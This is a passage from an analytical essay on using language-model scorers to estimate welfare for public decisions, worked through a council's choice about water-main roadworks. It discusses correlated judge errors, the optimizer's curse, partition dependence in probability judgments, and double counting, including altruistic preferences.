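For the water main, the equivalent would be to have some residents keep a diary during similar roadworks elsewhere. Forty diaries might be too few. With the mix of sound and light sleepers described earlier, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average of 40 diaries has a standard error of about 0.14, as large as the offset that reverses the choice. Four hundred diaries would reduce the standard error to 0.045, but a council with that many would have little need for a model to score the residents. Lin similarly found that the models' ratings added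 little to the 40 questionnaires alone when estimating how many people were above the threshold.

### Asking several scorers

Averaging over several models should help less when they make the same mistakes, which they often do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the earlier formula for correlated errors, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to these shared mistakes.

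The errors of newer and better models may be even more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth only 1.4 independent ones. If welfare scores behave in the same way, averaging three scorers would cut the random error by only 16%, rather than the 42% expected if their errors were independent.

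Hossain and colleagues made their panel of judges more independent by mixing strong models with weaker ones. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. On one of the two datasets, however, the three strong models voting alone were more accurate than the mixture (93.3% to 91.5%), so independence gained by adding weaker judges does not always improve accuracy.

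The correlation also doesn't capture any error that is the same in every case. If three scorers all add 0.14 to every score, their average is also 0.14 too high. In Lin's study, averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three answer formats raised the dependability of the scores from 0.11 to only 0.53. A dependability of 1 would mean that the scores differed only because the participants did.

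Running the aggregator once with each scorer's numbers is probably more useful than averaging them. If the night works win with one scorer's numbers and lose with another's, the council learns that its choice depends on the scorer, which an average would have hidden.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when every estimate is right on average, the highest one is usually too high, because picking the maximum selects for favourable errors as well as for good options. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

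The optimizer's curse weakens as the options get further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. When true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the winner's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the original article.

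The highest estimate tends to overstate the true value by more when the list is longer. Suppose the council ranks thirty street repairs whose true values average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 400. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 500, since variances add. The highest of the thirty estimates will be about 2.04 standard deviations above the average, at roughly 2,020, but the true value of that repair will average only about 1,370.

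The overstatement does no harm if the council only wants to pick one repair, because the repair with the highest estimate is still the best bet. It matters when the council compares the winner with its cost, or with doing nothing, which has a total of exactly zero and no error. If three plans would each do 200 units of harm, and each is estimated with an error of 400, at least one will look beneficial 67% of the time. A program that picks the highest total will then choose a harmful plan over doing nothing.

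*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two kinds of error, for systems that try out changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. The average overstatement is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + c.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For the thirty streets, h² is 300²/500², or 0.36, so the first term is 0.64 × 500 × 2.04, or about 650. The last term, c, is the average error common to all the candidates. It doesn't affect which candidate wins, but it adds in full to the winner's apparent advantage over the status quo.

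In a decomposed welfare estimator, shared errors affect the options unequally. An offset in the scores adds more to the totals of options with more person-periods, and an error in a group's score changes the total more when the group is larger. Options that affect many people will tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a long ranked list, partly because their totals are the least certain.

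### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull the uncertain ones harder. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts, sets out the usual formula:

adjusted value = μ + B × (estimate − μ), with B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here μ is the average of the options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard error of the estimate. For the thirty streets, B is 0.36, and the winner's estimate shrinks from 2,020 to about 1,370, which is what the council should expect.

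Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when every estimate has the same standard error, but it can change which option is chosen when the standard errors differ. Suppose one repair has an estimate of 2,000 with a standard error of 600, and another has an estimate of 1,700 with a standard error of 150. If μ is 1,000 and τ is 300, shrinkage reduces the first estimate's distance above μ to a fifth of its original size and the second's to four fifths, giving 1,200 and 1,560.

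Smith and Winkler's own solution was of this type. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recounts that they used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar article a year later. This method can estimate μ and τ from the options themselves, and it works well where researchers run many comparable experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested a version at Meta, in simulations and on real experiments, and it reduced the bias more than existing methods. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the purpose is to choose the best option or to estimate its value.

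Unlike Meta's experiments, a scorer's answers don't come with known standard errors. Running the same prompt twenty times measures only how much the answers vary between runs. A model that returns the same wrong score every time would appear to have a standard error of zero, so the formula would not shrink its estimate. Shrinkage also doesn't remove an error shared by all thirty streets, because that error shifts μ as well. The council needs some outside comparison, such as diaries from past roadworks, to learn how wrong the scores usually are.

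A scorer with a good record on past cases can still be wrong about new ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data from randomised treatments, yet the treatment it recommends achieves none of the predicted benefit. The model is wrong only where the data are sparse, and the treatment with the highest prediction is in that region. A welfare scorer that does well on ordinary roadworks could fail in the same way on an unusual proposal, and a badly inflated score is quite likely to put that proposal first. The council should spend most of its checking on the top-ranked option, and try it on one street before paying for thirty.

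## How much does the answer depend on how the problem is cut up?

Before the scorer answers, somebody has to divide the time into periods, the future into outcomes and the town into groups. The division would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but the scorer's answers often depend on it, so two councils with the same facts can get different totals.

### A month or thirty nights

Suppose the council asks the scorer to rate a whole month of night works with one number, on a scale where a day with a heavy cold is −1, and the scorer gives −3. When asked about a single night, the same scorer gives −0.5, which adds up to −15 over thirty nights. The month comes out five times as bad when it is scored one night at a time.

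The experiments on painful episodes by Kahneman, Redelmeier and colleagues suggest why a score for the whole month might be so small. Patients' later ratings followed the pain at the worst and final moments rather than the length of the episode, a pattern called the peak–end rule. This rule also explains why most people chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial. Suppose (with made-up figures) that the pain is 8 for the 60 seconds of the short trial, and that in the long trial it then falls steadily from 8 to 6 over another 30 seconds. The long trial contains 690 units of pain instead of 480, but the average of its worst and last moments is 7 instead of 8.

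A rating like this has no unit of time, so it can't serve as a total. People mostly write about bad months afterwards, and a model trained on their accounts may well score a month the same way, though this is an inference from experiments on people.

Scoring one option by the episode and the other by the day is especially dangerous. If the scorer gives −3 for one month of noise and −3.5 for two, the night works total only −6,100 and look far better than a day closure scored by the day, at −24,584. Scoring everything by the episode might restore the order, since the closure comes to about −3,000 if a trader's forty days score −20 and the patient's twenty years score −50. But the twenty years of disability would then contribute half a unit to that total instead of 584, because scoring by the episode shrinks the longest effects the most.

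Very short periods cause a different error. At −0.5 a night, each of eight hours should score −0.0625. A scorer that answers in tenths has to round that to 0 or −0.1, and −0.1 an hour adds up to −24 over the month. A night is a better unit because people have some experience of judging one, and the harm is large enough to register on the scale.

### Listing more ways for a thing to happen

Dividing the outcomes changes their probabilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained how in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability that A holds rather than B is

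s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is *support*, the strength of the evidence that a person sees for a description. A general description such as "an accident" usually gets less support than "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident". Spelling out the parts, which the theory calls unpacking, therefore raises the judged probability.

Doctors do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995). Half divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, the same possibilities, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", got a total of 69%. The probability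 of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

Both groups knew that their answers had to add up to 100%, so the estimator's check on the sum of the probabilities would not catch this error.

Asking about each of several outcomes separately gives probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a man with a heart attack, and asked each for the chance of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living one to ten years and 69% for living longer, a total of 164%. Medical students' answers for only two possibilities, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, added up to 99%, as support theory predicts. However, *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports sums both above and below 100% for two-way questions.

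Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered a simpler account in 2005, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They proposed that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. As a result, the answer changes when the same possibilities are divided into different categories, which is called *partition dependence*. They found it in five studies, for separate events and for continuous quantities. Knowledge of the subject weakened it, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

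A weighted average captures the idea, and *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model of this form. If an event takes up m of the K entries on a list, then

judged probability = λ × m/K + (1 − λ) × p,

where p is what the person's evidence supports and λ is the pull towards equal shares. Suppose the scorer has a λ of 0.2 and evidence for a 0.01 chance of a seriously delayed ambulance. The council takes the chance of an overrun from the contractor's records, so the night works stay at −33,000.

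| How the list describes a delay | Entries on the list | Total chance of a delay | Day closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 2 | 0.108 | −30,307 |
| Two entries, by cause | 3 | 0.141 | −32,254 |
| Three entries, by cause | 4 | 0.158 | −33,227 |

With three causes on the list, the night works become the better plan, although nobody has learned anything new about ambulances.

Partition dependence in people is real but probably smaller than the first studies suggested. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a replication by Ding and Feldman with 603 Americans. The replication supported partition dependence in most scenarios, but seven of the eleven effects were smaller than the originals and two were indistinguishable from zero.

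The effect persists when people have money at stake. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which people traded bets on the temperature in Münster. The prices implied a 35.4% chance of 20 to 23.9 degrees and a 49.6% chance of anything warmer, which add up to 85%, but a bet on the two ranges combined traded at 70.7%. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, the effect also persists when people are asked for a range of probabilities.

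### Do language models do the same?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. Newer work shows that the direction of the error depends on the model.

In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) studied models that look at an image and return a probability for each answer on a list. One model gave 98% to the correct answer that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave that option only 31%. Across 3,427 merged options, this model's probability for the merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum for its parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option came out at least 5 points below its most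 likely part, although an option can't logically be less likely than one of its parts. The largest model in the family, with 26 billion parameters, had an average shortfall of 5.4 points.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models, in separate requests, whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied to a text. The probabilities from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, added up to 1.14 on average. The probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, taken from the probabilities of its first word, added up to 0.71. Unpacking predicts a higher probability for "X or Y" than for the equivalent "not Z", but neither model gave one. A correction factor borrowed from the human experiments would therefore make some models' estimates worse.

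Li and colleagues divided Jev's three answers by their sum so that they added up to 1, but the results still differed by almost 0.10 on average from the probabilities Jev gave when all three labels appeared in one question.

The most relevant test for a 2026 system is by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*. Seven recent models read short sets of records, such as conflicting newspaper reports on whether a textile plant will close, with each paper's track record. In separate prompts, a model gave the chance of closure, the chance that a certain paper was careful, and the chance of closure if that paper was careful or careless. Code combined the last three kinds of answer into a second estimate:

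P(closure) = P(careful) × P(closure | careful) + P(careless) × P(closure | careless).

The direct and combined estimates differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were larger for the other models, and they remained substantial for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference.

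Every question had a known answer, so Potash could also check which estimate was closer to it. The combined estimate was closer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. This is evidence against splitting probability questions by default. It doesn't contradict MacGregor and Armstrong's result, because they found that splitting helped with quantities in the millions, while Potash used only probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

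### Long chains of conditions

Some outcomes require several things to go right. Suppose the council plans to compensate the traders, and the scheme needs a vote, a budget transfer, an insurer's consent, a working application form, enough applicants and payment before the shops run out of cash. The scorer separately gives each step an 80% chance. The product is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the scheme looks likely to fail.

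A cautious person who won't go above 80% for anything can make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance each. The same method would have given 12.5% with three stages and 0.1% with ten. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2% was wrong.

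The usual reply is that multiplication is correct and the inputs were wrong. The rule for a chain is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

so each step needs its probability given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Success at one step is often evidence about the next. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the council's staff are well organised, in which case each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a 25% chance that they aren't, in which case each succeeds 26% of the time. Any step taken alone has an 80% chance. But the right numbers to multiply are 80%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 98% and 98%, and the scheme has a 66% chance of working.

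This answers most of the objection, and the problem is easy to fix. The prompt for the fourth step, for example, should state that the first three have succeeded. That doesn't correct a scorer's tendency to avoid high probabilities. If each step has a 98% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, but the scorer never goes above 90%, the estimate for six steps is at most 53% instead of 89%.

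The product also isn't always lower or worse than the direct estimate. Many questions in Potash's study concerned a claim that was true only if all its parts were. On these questions, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its combined ones, and Gemini's direct answers were lower.

### An average person or several groups

A score for a typical member of a group can miss harm that falls on a few, as it did with the light sleepers. It can also miss harm that lasts longer for some members than for others. Suppose 135 of the 150 traders recover as soon as the street reopens, but the other 15 never do and lose 2 a day for the remaining 325 days of the year. That adds 9,750 to the harm of the day closure, bringing its total to −34,334, and the night works become the better option.

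An average of about −5.6 a day for every trader would give the same total. But the scorer couldn't work out that average without the number of shops that were close to failing, and a council that has this number can just as easily score those shops separately.

Grouping also limits which actions the system can consider. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives an example with five users of a social network: two extremists, two moderates, and one person who connects the two pairs. The best policy is to sanction only the extremists. A model that groups the extremists with the connector has to treat all three alike, so it can't choose that policy. Similarly, a council that lists only "traders" won't think of compensating just the 15 shops that might close.

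The scorer should rate each group's members on the fixed scale and never divide a set number of points among the groups. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that the way beneficiaries were grouped affected how people divided money among them. A scorer dividing points might similarly give traders a larger share if the list had separate entries for "shop owners" and "shop staff".

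### When the parts affect one another

Scoring the nights separately avoids duration neglect, but it can miss harm that builds up. For example, the first bad night might score −0.5, and every further night in a row might be 0.02 worse than the last.

| How the system scores the 30 nights | Total for one resident |
|---|---|
| 30 separate nights, with no mention of the others | −15.0 |
| Two runs of 15 nights, each scored as a fresh start | −19.2 |
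| 30 nights, each described with those before it | −23.7 |

The remedy is to keep the nights separate in the code but include the history in the prompt, so that the scorer rates "the twenty-third bad night in a row". The council then needs scores for several points in the month instead of one.

People can affect one another in the same way. If a woman who cares for her disabled son loses sleep, he may get worse care, and his recovery may depend on hers. Kanwal and colleagues write welfare at one moment as

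U = Σ (one term for each person) + Σ (one term for each linked pair).

The estimator's formula has only the first sum. It can still include the son's loss if his prompt says that his mother is exhausted, but the council must then make sure that her score doesn't also include it. Describing every possible link is impractical, since 2,000 residents form 1,999,000 pairs.

Kanwal and colleagues argue that adding up effects over many people is efficient when the links between them are weak, or when the problem nearly splits into separate pieces. It takes a lot of computation when consequences depend on one another through many steps. In their simplest model, doubling the number of people and links roughly halves how far ahead one can look with the same amount of computation.

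Looking too few steps ahead can reverse a choice. In the social network example, sanctioning the connector along with the extremists looks better over two steps, with a welfare of −0.088 against −0.297. Over ten steps it looks worse, at −0.715 against −0.581, because resentment has had time to build. The paper is theoretical and the network is invented, but the argument gives a usable rule, which is to divide the problem where the links are weakest. For the roadworks, this probably means dividing it by household. Neighbours' lost sleep has little effect on one another, but a mother and son should go into the same prompt.

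### How fine should the division be?

Finer categories let the system treat different cases differently, but each extra question can add error. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines this trade-off for forecasts in which the forecaster estimates a quantity in each of several scenarios and weights the estimates by the scenarios' probabilities. Earlier analyses assumed that these estimates stay equally precise however many scenarios there are. According to the paper, that assumption is unreasonable and, for some quantities, mathematically impossible. If precision can change with the number of scenarios, splitting the forecast never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and in still others helps only near the best number of scenarios.

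A made-up example shows how there can be a best number of categories. Suppose that lumping unlike cases together causes an error of 12/k when there are k categories, and that the question about each category adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The typical error of the total is then √(144/k² + 4k).

| Categories | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 12.2 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

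Most of the gain comes from the first split or two, and sixteen categories are worse than two. A real council won't know these error sizes, but by the same logic it should split a group when it has evidence that the members differ and the difference might change the ranking. A subgroup shifts the group's average by its share of the members times the gap between its score and everyone else's, so a 1% subgroup has to be very different to matter.

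Redelmeier and colleagues advised comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail when listing outcomes. For example, a list should not name three causes of a delayed ambulance but have a single entry for everything else that might happen.

### Running several divisions

Since no single division is clearly right, the program can compute the totals under several and report them all. Four versions of the water-main problem give these results:

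| Division | Night works | Day closure | Less harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | −33,000 | −24,584 | Day closure |
| Ambulance delay listed as three causes | −33,000 | −33,227 | Night works |
| Failing shops scored separately | −33,000 | −34,334 | Night works |
| Each night scored with its history | −55,740 | −24,584 | Day closure |

Counting the rows and declaring a tie would be a mistake, because the second row reflects a bias in the scorer that the ambulance service's records would correct. The third and fourth rows contain real harms that the original table missed, so both belong in the same total. Including them gives −55,740 for the night works and −34,334 for the closure, so the closure wins by more than it did at the start.

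Disagreement between different ways of dividing a problem is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. In Potash's study, when a model's direct and combined estimates were far apart, the average error of the direct estimate was two to five times as large as when they nearly agreed. The same kind of check works for events still years away, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies it to forecasts of share returns. Potash found no general rule for whether to trust the direct or the combined estimate. When the two were far apart, the combined estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the estimates from every division can be off by the same amount.

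Training can make a model less sensitive to how a problem is divided. Noh and colleagues trained their smallest model on regrouped versions of the same questions, which cut the average mismatch between groupings from 14.8 to 5.8 percentage points without lowering its accuracy. A council that rents a model from a large company usually can't train it this way.

The extra questions cost little. Potash paid about $4 for 1,590 answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two most consistent models, and about $70 for the same number from Grok 4.7. People's time costs more, because somebody has to design each division and explain why the totals differ. With several divisions, an official who already prefers one plan also has more chances to find a table that supports it, so the council should choose the divisions before anyone sees the totals.

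## How does the same effect get counted twice?

Splitting a problem into more parts makes it easier to add the same loss more than once. The estimator's formula has one welfare score for each person in each period of each outcome. Double counting often starts when a program departs from this by listing a person twice or splitting one score into overlapping effects. It can also happen within a single score, or when someone adds up the benefits of several actions.

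### People on the list twice

Suppose a language model drafts the list for the day closure and includes both "150 traders" and "60 café owners". The café owners are already among the 150 traders, so the code counts their forty bad days twice. This subtracts an extra 60 × 40 × 4 = 9,600 and lowers the day closure's total from −24,584 to −34,184. The night works, at −33,000, now look like the better plan.

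A person can belong to two groups, as long as the same loss isn't scored in both. A trader who lives above the shop, for example, loses sleep under the night works and customers under the day closure, so they belong with the residents for the first plan and with the traders for the second.

### A cause and its consequence

The scorer gave a trader −4 for a day of lost business. Losing money is bad mostly because of what follows from it, such as worry, arguments at home or a cancelled holiday, and the −4 probably covers all of that. Adding a separate line for the traders' distress, at −2 a day, increases the total harm by 150 × 40 × 2 = 12,000. The day closure's score then falls to −36,584, which is worse than the score for the night works.

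The council could split the score into −2 for what the money would have bought and −2 for the distress, which again adds up to −4. But each question would then have to state what it leaves out, and the scorer would have to follow that instruction.

Government economists face the same problem. UK government departments must follow *The Green Book (2026)* when comparing the costs, benefits and risks of public proposals. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), a supplement to an earlier edition, values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Analysts may add this to money values for income, health or crime, but only where the two don't include the same effect.

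The guidance illustrates this with an invented programme of courses and volunteering for 10,000 unemployed young people:

| Effect | What goes into the sum | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 0.4 points of life satisfaction for a year, or £5,200 for each person who finishes | Later gains in wellbeing that come from getting a job |
| Income from a job | £10,456 a year after lost benefit payments, weighted by 2.4 for a low earner, or £25,094 | – |
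| Other effects of having a job | 0.46 points of life satisfaction, or £5,980 a year | The effect of income on life satisfaction |
| Less crime | Home Office estimates of the cost of crime, which draw on QALYs | A separate gain in wellbeing from less crime |
| Better health | Nothing beyond the life-satisfaction gain | QALYs, which serve only as a cross-check |

The two entries for a job add up to £31,074 a year for each extra person in work. They can be added because the studies behind the 0.46 held income constant, so that figure measures the effect of a job on people apart from the wage. If the studies had not controlled for income, the analyst would be counting the wage twice. The Scottish Government, using the same method in an evaluation, likewise cites survey data in which moving into work is associated with higher life satisfaction even after controlling for income.

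Benefit payments need similar care, because the government saves the £6,600 a year that a young person stops receiving. HM Treasury subtracts this amount from the young person's gain and adds it to the government's. Without the weight of 2.4, the two entries cancel and leave the full wage of £17,056.

Strict rules against double counting can also leave out real effects. The example's flow chart lists reduced fear of crime as a gain in wellbeing, and people who are never victims can feel that fear. But HM Treasury adds no wellbeing effect for crime, so this gain may be missing from the sum.

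Double counting is harder to detect for a council with a learned scorer than for the Treasury's analysts, because a score of −4 comes without the list of controlled variables that a statistical study provides. The council can ask the model what it included, but the explanation may not match how the model arrived at the score.

### Chances and durations that enter twice

The prompt for the patient should describe a day of serious disability. Suppose it instead describes "a 1% chance that a late ambulance leaves someone seriously disabled". The scorer might answer −0.08 instead of −8, since that is the expected harm. The code then multiplies by 0.01 again, and the patient's contribution shrinks from −584 to about −6. This error is likely to go unnoticed because it makes a harm look smaller and doesn't add an extra line to the table.

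Duration can also be counted twice. If the scorer is told that the noise will last only a month, it may soften the residents' score from −0.5 to −0.3 on the grounds that people can tolerate anything for a month. The code still multiplies by 66,000 person-days, so the night works come to −19,800 and become the better plan. A night's score can depend on the bad nights before it, but it shouldn't improve just because few nights remain, unless knowing this makes the night easier to bear.

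Figures from outside the model can also already include a probability or a duration. HM Treasury tells analysts to halve a life-satisfaction effect that lasts six months. In another of its examples, the effect of a support programme is already averaged over a whole year, so an analyst who scaled it down because the programme was short would adjust for time twice.

A study for the water company Anglian Water measured how much less satisfied customers were with their lives after real floods. At HM Treasury's rates, its results put the harm of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property. Surveys that asked about reducing the risk of such a flood gave £101,500. HM Treasury suggests that the gap may partly reflect the difference between a flood that has happened and a hypothetical risk, and that there is a case for lowering the higher figure because it treats the flood as certain. An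 estimator should multiply a value for a certain flood by the probability of a flood. If the value came from a question about risk, the estimator has to check whether the answer already allows for that probability before multiplying.

### Two actions and one result

So far the council has compared whole plans, but it may also want to know what each part of a plan achieves. Suppose it could protect ambulances by paying a marshal to keep a lane open, or by parking a second ambulance on the far side of the works. Either would remove almost all of the risk, so each is worth about 584 on its own. Together they are also worth about 584, because they remove the same risk. Adding the two benefits gives 1,168, which might persuade the council to pay for both.

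Actions that depend on each other cause the opposite problem. Suppose the 15 shops that might never recover need both a grant and an adviser to help them apply, and saving them would prevent 9,750 units of harm. Adding either one when the other is already in place prevents all 9,750. That figure is right for deciding whether to drop one and keep the other, but counting it once for each gives 19,500, when the two together prevent only 9,750.

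The remedy is to treat each combination as a separate action, so that the program compares "grant only", "adviser only", "both" and "neither". This quickly becomes impractical, since ten measures have 1,024 combinations. The council can limit the work by combining only the measures that affect the same outcome for the same people.

### Does concern for other people count?

A trader's partner, parents and friends may all want the shop to survive. Economists have long disagreed about whether to include their concern in the sum, and the amounts can be large. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

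Bergstrom's main example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who could pay an extra $250 a month for a larger flat with a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits total $200 if the sum includes only what each would pay for their own room, which is less than the extra rent. Adding what each would pay for the other's room raises the total to $300 and makes the flat look worthwhile.

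But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Each is $25 worse off and, because they are fond of each other, also regrets the other's loss. The $300 included Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but left out her regret at Bob's higher rent. Once the sum includes their concern for each other's losses as well as gains, that concern gives no reason to take the flat.

Bergstrom proves a more general result for people who respect one another's view of what is good for them. If the private benefits of a project exceed its cost, the cost can be shared so that somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. A project that fails this test may still be worth doing, since some people would accept a private loss for the sake of others. The result also doesn't cover people who care about only one part of another person's life. If someone values a neighbour's safety but doesn't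 mind the neighbour's higher taxes, Bergstrom reports that the right figure lies between the private and the altruistic totals.

Milgrom (1993) also concluded, in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, that cost-benefit sums should use private values. According to Bergstrom, the economist Michael Hanemann objected that valuing something for another person's sake is as legitimate as valuing it for any other reason. *Citizen Preferences and BCA* also considers asking what people would pay if they were uncertain of their own position in society.

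Survey answers can mix private and altruistic values without anyone intending it. In *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, Johansson and Kriström (2021) worked out how a person who cares about someone else would answer a yes-or-no question about an improvement funded by a charge on both people. In their numerical example, the improvement is worth 198 to the respondent privately, but the respondent would agree to a charge of up to 264 because the other person gains more from it. When the other person gains less, the limit drops to 159. Johansson and Kriström suggest asking one group about private value and another about total value, along with questions about motives. A council could ask a scorer for both values and see how far the answers differ.

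Ronald Dworkin made a parallel argument about preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously*. He separated personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, for how other people should fare. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought utilitarians should ignore external preferences, even kindly ones, and called including them a form of double counting. If external preferences count, a person's weight depends partly on how much other people like or respect them.

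Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that this argument assumes its conclusion, because counting external preferences is double counting only if there is already some reason to leave them out. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is *under*counting, because it denies equal treatment to the people who hold them. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase to summarise the argument, not to make it.

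John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, took different positions in different works on which preferences to count. Chang describes a version of his view in which a person's concern for family and friends counts among their personal preferences. Ng (1999) reports in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that Harsanyi suggested in 1995 leaving out all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

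Ng divides concern for others into two parts, which settles much of the dispute for a system that adds up welfare. The *minding effect* is a change in a person's happiness caused by what happens to someone else. The *concerning effect* is a willingness to help someone else even if doing so makes the helper less happy overall. Ng would include the minding effect but not the concerning effect.

For example, two people have to choose between states x and y. The first person cares only about their own welfare. The second also cares about the first, so the second person's utility is their own welfare plus half of the first person's.

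| State | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Sum of welfare | Second person's utility | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

State x has more total welfare, but y has the higher sum of utilities because that sum includes the first person's welfare one and a half times. Even the second person prefers x, though their concern for the first person gives y the higher sum.

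The distortion would disappear if everybody received the same amount of concern, since every person's welfare would then get the same extra weight, but people usually receive different amounts. If a trader has four relatives who each give the trader's welfare half weight, the sum includes it three times, but includes the lost sleep of a resident with no family or friends only once. Dworkin had the same worry about people whom others like less.

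Some economists doubt that pure concern exists, since people who help others may do so because they enjoy it. Ng answers with a thought experiment in which a devil gives someone two seconds to choose between two buttons. One sends that person to bliss and everybody else to hell. The other makes the person's bliss slightly smaller and sends everybody else somewhere pleasant. The person will forget the choice at once, so guilt can't affect their happiness. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, which shows concern for others that doesn't add to their own welfare.

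Distress felt for others is a real loss to the person who feels it. Ng compares two women, one of whom must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would grieve for her. Ng thinks most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. The relatives' grief is a loss in their own lives, so adding it doesn't count her death twice. Likewise, if 100 traders have partners who each lose 0.5 a day to worry, the council should add 100 × 40 × 0.5, or 2,000, to the harm of the day closure. It should leave out the partners' bare wish that the shops do well.

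This rule avoids Hart's objection if the estimator measures how people's lives go, because a wish that doesn't affect a person's welfare isn't part of what the sum is meant to measure. The rule is harder to defend for someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants, since the partner wants the shop to survive. Scores derived from choices raise a similar problem. For example, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices could include concern for others, so adding them across people might repeat the error in Ng's table.

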